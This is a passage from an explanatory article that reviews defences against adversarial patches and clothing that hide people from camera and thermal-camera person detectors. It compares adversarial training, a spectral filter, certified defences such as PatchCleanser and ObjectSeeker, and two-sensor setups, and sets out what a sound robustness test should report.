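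The table compares precision with adversarial training alone and after the researchers added the filter, using the strongest attack they found in each case:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% → 96.1% | 93.9% → 94.8% | 66.3% → 64.7% |
| Cardboard patch | 55.5% → 88.0% | 30.5% → 77.5% | 38.3% → 60.5% |
| T-shirt patch | 9.6% → 62.0% | 7.2% → 49.0% | 43.5% → 50.4% |
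| Repeating texture | 29.1% → 70.1% | 30.1% → 66.6% | 57.4% → 67.3% |
| Camouflage | 39.6% → 54.6% | 18.3% → 31.8% | 51.4% → 53.1% |

The filter was least effective against camouflage on Faster R-CNN and FCOS, probably because camouflage's limited range of colours also limits its contrast. The YOLOv8 results are less impressive than they look, because the detector's precision is poor even without an attack. The study also reports that the filter leads earlier defences by 10.15 points on YOLOv8, but its own table shows a lead of only 4.67 points over LGS with adversarial training.

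The full defence takes 56.8 milliseconds per picture instead of 22.5, so the same graphics card can process about 18 pictures a second instead of 44. It did not reduce ordinary accuracy on the photographs of people. On COCO, which covers a much broader range of objects, a stricter accuracy score fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

#### The missing clothing test

Zhang and colleagues ran a physical test on 192 recorded frames of each of two older outfits, the repeating texture and the camouflage. The undefended Faster R-CNN scored 0.2% on the texture and 5.9% on the camouflage. Adversarial training alone raised these scores to 99.0% and 100%, and adding the filter brought both to 100%. Both outfits used patterns computed on the undefended detector. In the nine-defence trial, adversarial training also almost completely stopped outfits of that kind, but it failed against clothes designed to defeat it.

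The tests of PBCAT and the filter don't include the outfit that beat nine defences. PBCAT came out at about the same time as the clothing study, in October 2025. But the filter came out six months later, and it uses adversarially trained detectors from the same source as the one the outfit beat. Wei Zhang and Xiaolin Hu co-wrote all three studies, so the test should be easy to arrange. A fairer test would use new clothes designed to beat the new defences.

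### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that holds for every possible pattern up to a stated size, so it doesn't need tests against clever attackers. *PatchCleanser* is a certified defence for classifiers that works by covering parts of the picture.

Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and the patch is a square up to 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture's area. The program uses 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide, in six overlapping rows of six. Neighbouring masks start no more than 33 pixels apart, so the patch always fits completely under at least one of them. A patch over columns 40 to 71, for example, fits under the masks that cover columns 33 to 96. When a mask covers the whole patch, none of the patch's pixels reach the classifier, so they can't affect the label it gives.

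The program doesn't know which mask is the right one, so it works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it reports that label.
2. If they don't, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one and adds every possible second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, it reports that label. If no label passes, it reports the most common one from the first round.

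Suppose the clean picture shows a dog and the classifier labels it "dog" under every pair of masks. An attacker who wants "cat" can't make every first-round label "cat", because the mask that covers the patch gives "dog". If "cat" is in the minority, it fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label back to "dog". If "cat" is in the majority, the minority label "dog" passes the second round, because its first mask has already covered the patch. The program therefore reports "dog" whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

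To certify a test picture, researchers only have to check all the pairs of masks on the clean version. The best of the three classifiers tested in *PatchCleanser* had these results on ImageNet:

| Largest patch assumed | Pictures certified |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |

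Two patches of 1% each are harder to defend against than one of 2%. In a sample of 500 pictures, 45.8% were certified against the pair and 63.2% against the single patch.

With the 2% setting, ordinary accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. Each picture took about 0.67 seconds. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures. The certified share is measured on a test collection. A camera can't use certification to check its own answers, because certifying a picture requires knowing the correct label. Pictures that aren't certified may still resist an attack, but there is no guarantee.

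In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds with one, in which several masks cover every possible patch position. They report certified shares up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, with less computation. Their method still assumes one patch of known size.

#### Certified detectors

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes that certified robustness is harder to define for object detection. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) aims to guarantee that at least one box with the right label overlaps each object.

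Their program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. That makes 120 runs, plus one on the whole picture. A small patch will lie entirely on one side of many of these lines, so the detector can find the object from the other side without interference. The program doesn't need the patch's size or shape as input. One motorbike can produce a box in dozens of the runs, so the program also removes duplicates. It deletes a box from a partly blank picture if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box from the whole picture, and merges the rest.

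An attacker might exploit the deletion step by creating false boxes, so the proof puts a limit on the damage. Suppose that, from the clean side of a line, the detector draws a box that covers half of a person and lies entirely inside the person's outline. The program deletes this box only if another box covers more than 60% of it. That other box must then cover more than 30% of the person, so some box on the person always remains.

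For one square patch covering 1% of the picture, these are the shares of objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify:

| Detector and pictures | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Only the last column matters for clothing, and even its figures count any overlap with the object, however small, as a detection. The researchers set the detectors to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO when there was no attack. The defence lowered YOLOR's average precision on VOC from 94.3% to 92.9%. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, it could process 25 pictures a second.

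The assumed patch is also smaller than most clothes. In a view 4 metres wide and 3 metres high, a shirt front of 50 by 60 centimetres fills 2.5% of the picture, and trousers add more. Two people in patterned shirts would violate the assumption that there is only one patch. If the pattern covers nearly all of a person, blanking it out removes nearly everything the detector could use to find them.

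### Adding a second sensor

A heat camera records the heat coming from clothes rather than their colour, so a pattern printed in ordinary ink may have little effect on it. Suppose a patterned shirt hides its wearer from an ordinary camera in 90% of frames, and a heat camera misses the wearer in 10%. If the failures are independent, both cameras miss the wearer in only 9% of frames.

The benefit depends on how the software combines the two cameras. If either camera can raise the alarm, false alarms nearly double. Two cameras that each produce false alarms in 2% of frames produce them in almost 4% together. If an alarm requires a detection from both, false alarms almost disappear, but the shirt works in 91% of frames, slightly more often than against the ordinary camera alone.

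A print alone shouldn't fool lidar, but a cardboard box or an umbrella changes the shape the sensor records. None of the defence studies above tested lidar.

The failures also stop being independent if the attacker targets both sensors, as the designers of the visible-and-thermal clothing described earlier did. Heat cameras are also vulnerable on their own. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes patches that work through emissivity, which is how efficiently a surface gives off heat radiation. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so it looks cold to a heat camera even when it is as warm as the cloth around it. The researchers arranged foil and insulating tape in a grid of 8 by 6 cells, choosing the layout to make the detector's internal description of the person resemble that of the background.

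On digital heat pictures, the pattern hid people from YOLOv5 in 81.2% of cases. A random patch managed 5.4%, and an earlier adversarial pattern that resembles a QR code managed 15.8%. The choice of detector made a large difference:

| Detector | People hidden |
|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 85.8% |
| SSD | 82.0% |
| YOLOv5 | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.6% |
| DETR | 49.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 24.0% |

In physical tests, foil patches hid people in 94.5% of frames indoors, 82.4% among vegetation and 52.8% in a city, where buildings and other warm surfaces complicate the background. A pattern designed for the city raised the figure there to 80.4%, while one designed for vegetation lowered it to 31.0%. Chen and colleagues therefore built a patch that can switch between patterns using 24 electrically controlled cells. The study's summary gives success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but in the results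 the electrical device itself reached at most 82.4% among vegetation and 56.3% in the city.

The patches target only heat cameras, and the researchers say they don't yet work together with a pattern for visible light. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against replacing an ordinary camera with a heat camera than against using both.

### What a sound test has to report

Testing a defence takes more than one adaptive attack. Without adversarial training, the spectral filter had a precision of 71.7% under the direct attack and 58.8% under the low-contrast attack, so testing only the direct attack would have overstated its robustness by about 13 points. A certified defence can go without such testing, but only for the patch size and number that its proof assumes.

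The physical part of a test should use prints computed to fool the detector with its defence in place. Several people should wear them, with ordinary clothes as a control. Of the studies above, only the nine-defence trial used prints designed with any of its defences in mind. Reusing old recordings is cheaper, but it tests a defence only against older printed clothes.

A defence's benefit can vary widely between detectors. PBCAT improved the score against the cardboard patch by 40 points on Faster R-CNN but by only 4 on FCOS. So a buyer also needs a result for the detector in the product, which is often secret.

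Average precision combines many confidence thresholds, so an operator can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use. Some defences also raise an alarm when they suspect an attack. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence for detectors, raised false alarms of this kind on 5.2% of harmless VOC pictures in tests by Xiang and colleagues. On a camera recording 25 frames a second, that would be more than one false alarm every second.

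Finally, testers should report accuracy and speed without an attack, on varied pictures that include people in clothes with busy patterns. Nearly everyone who walks past a camera wears ordinary clothes, so even a small loss of accuracy when there is no attack could make the system miss more people than the attacks do.
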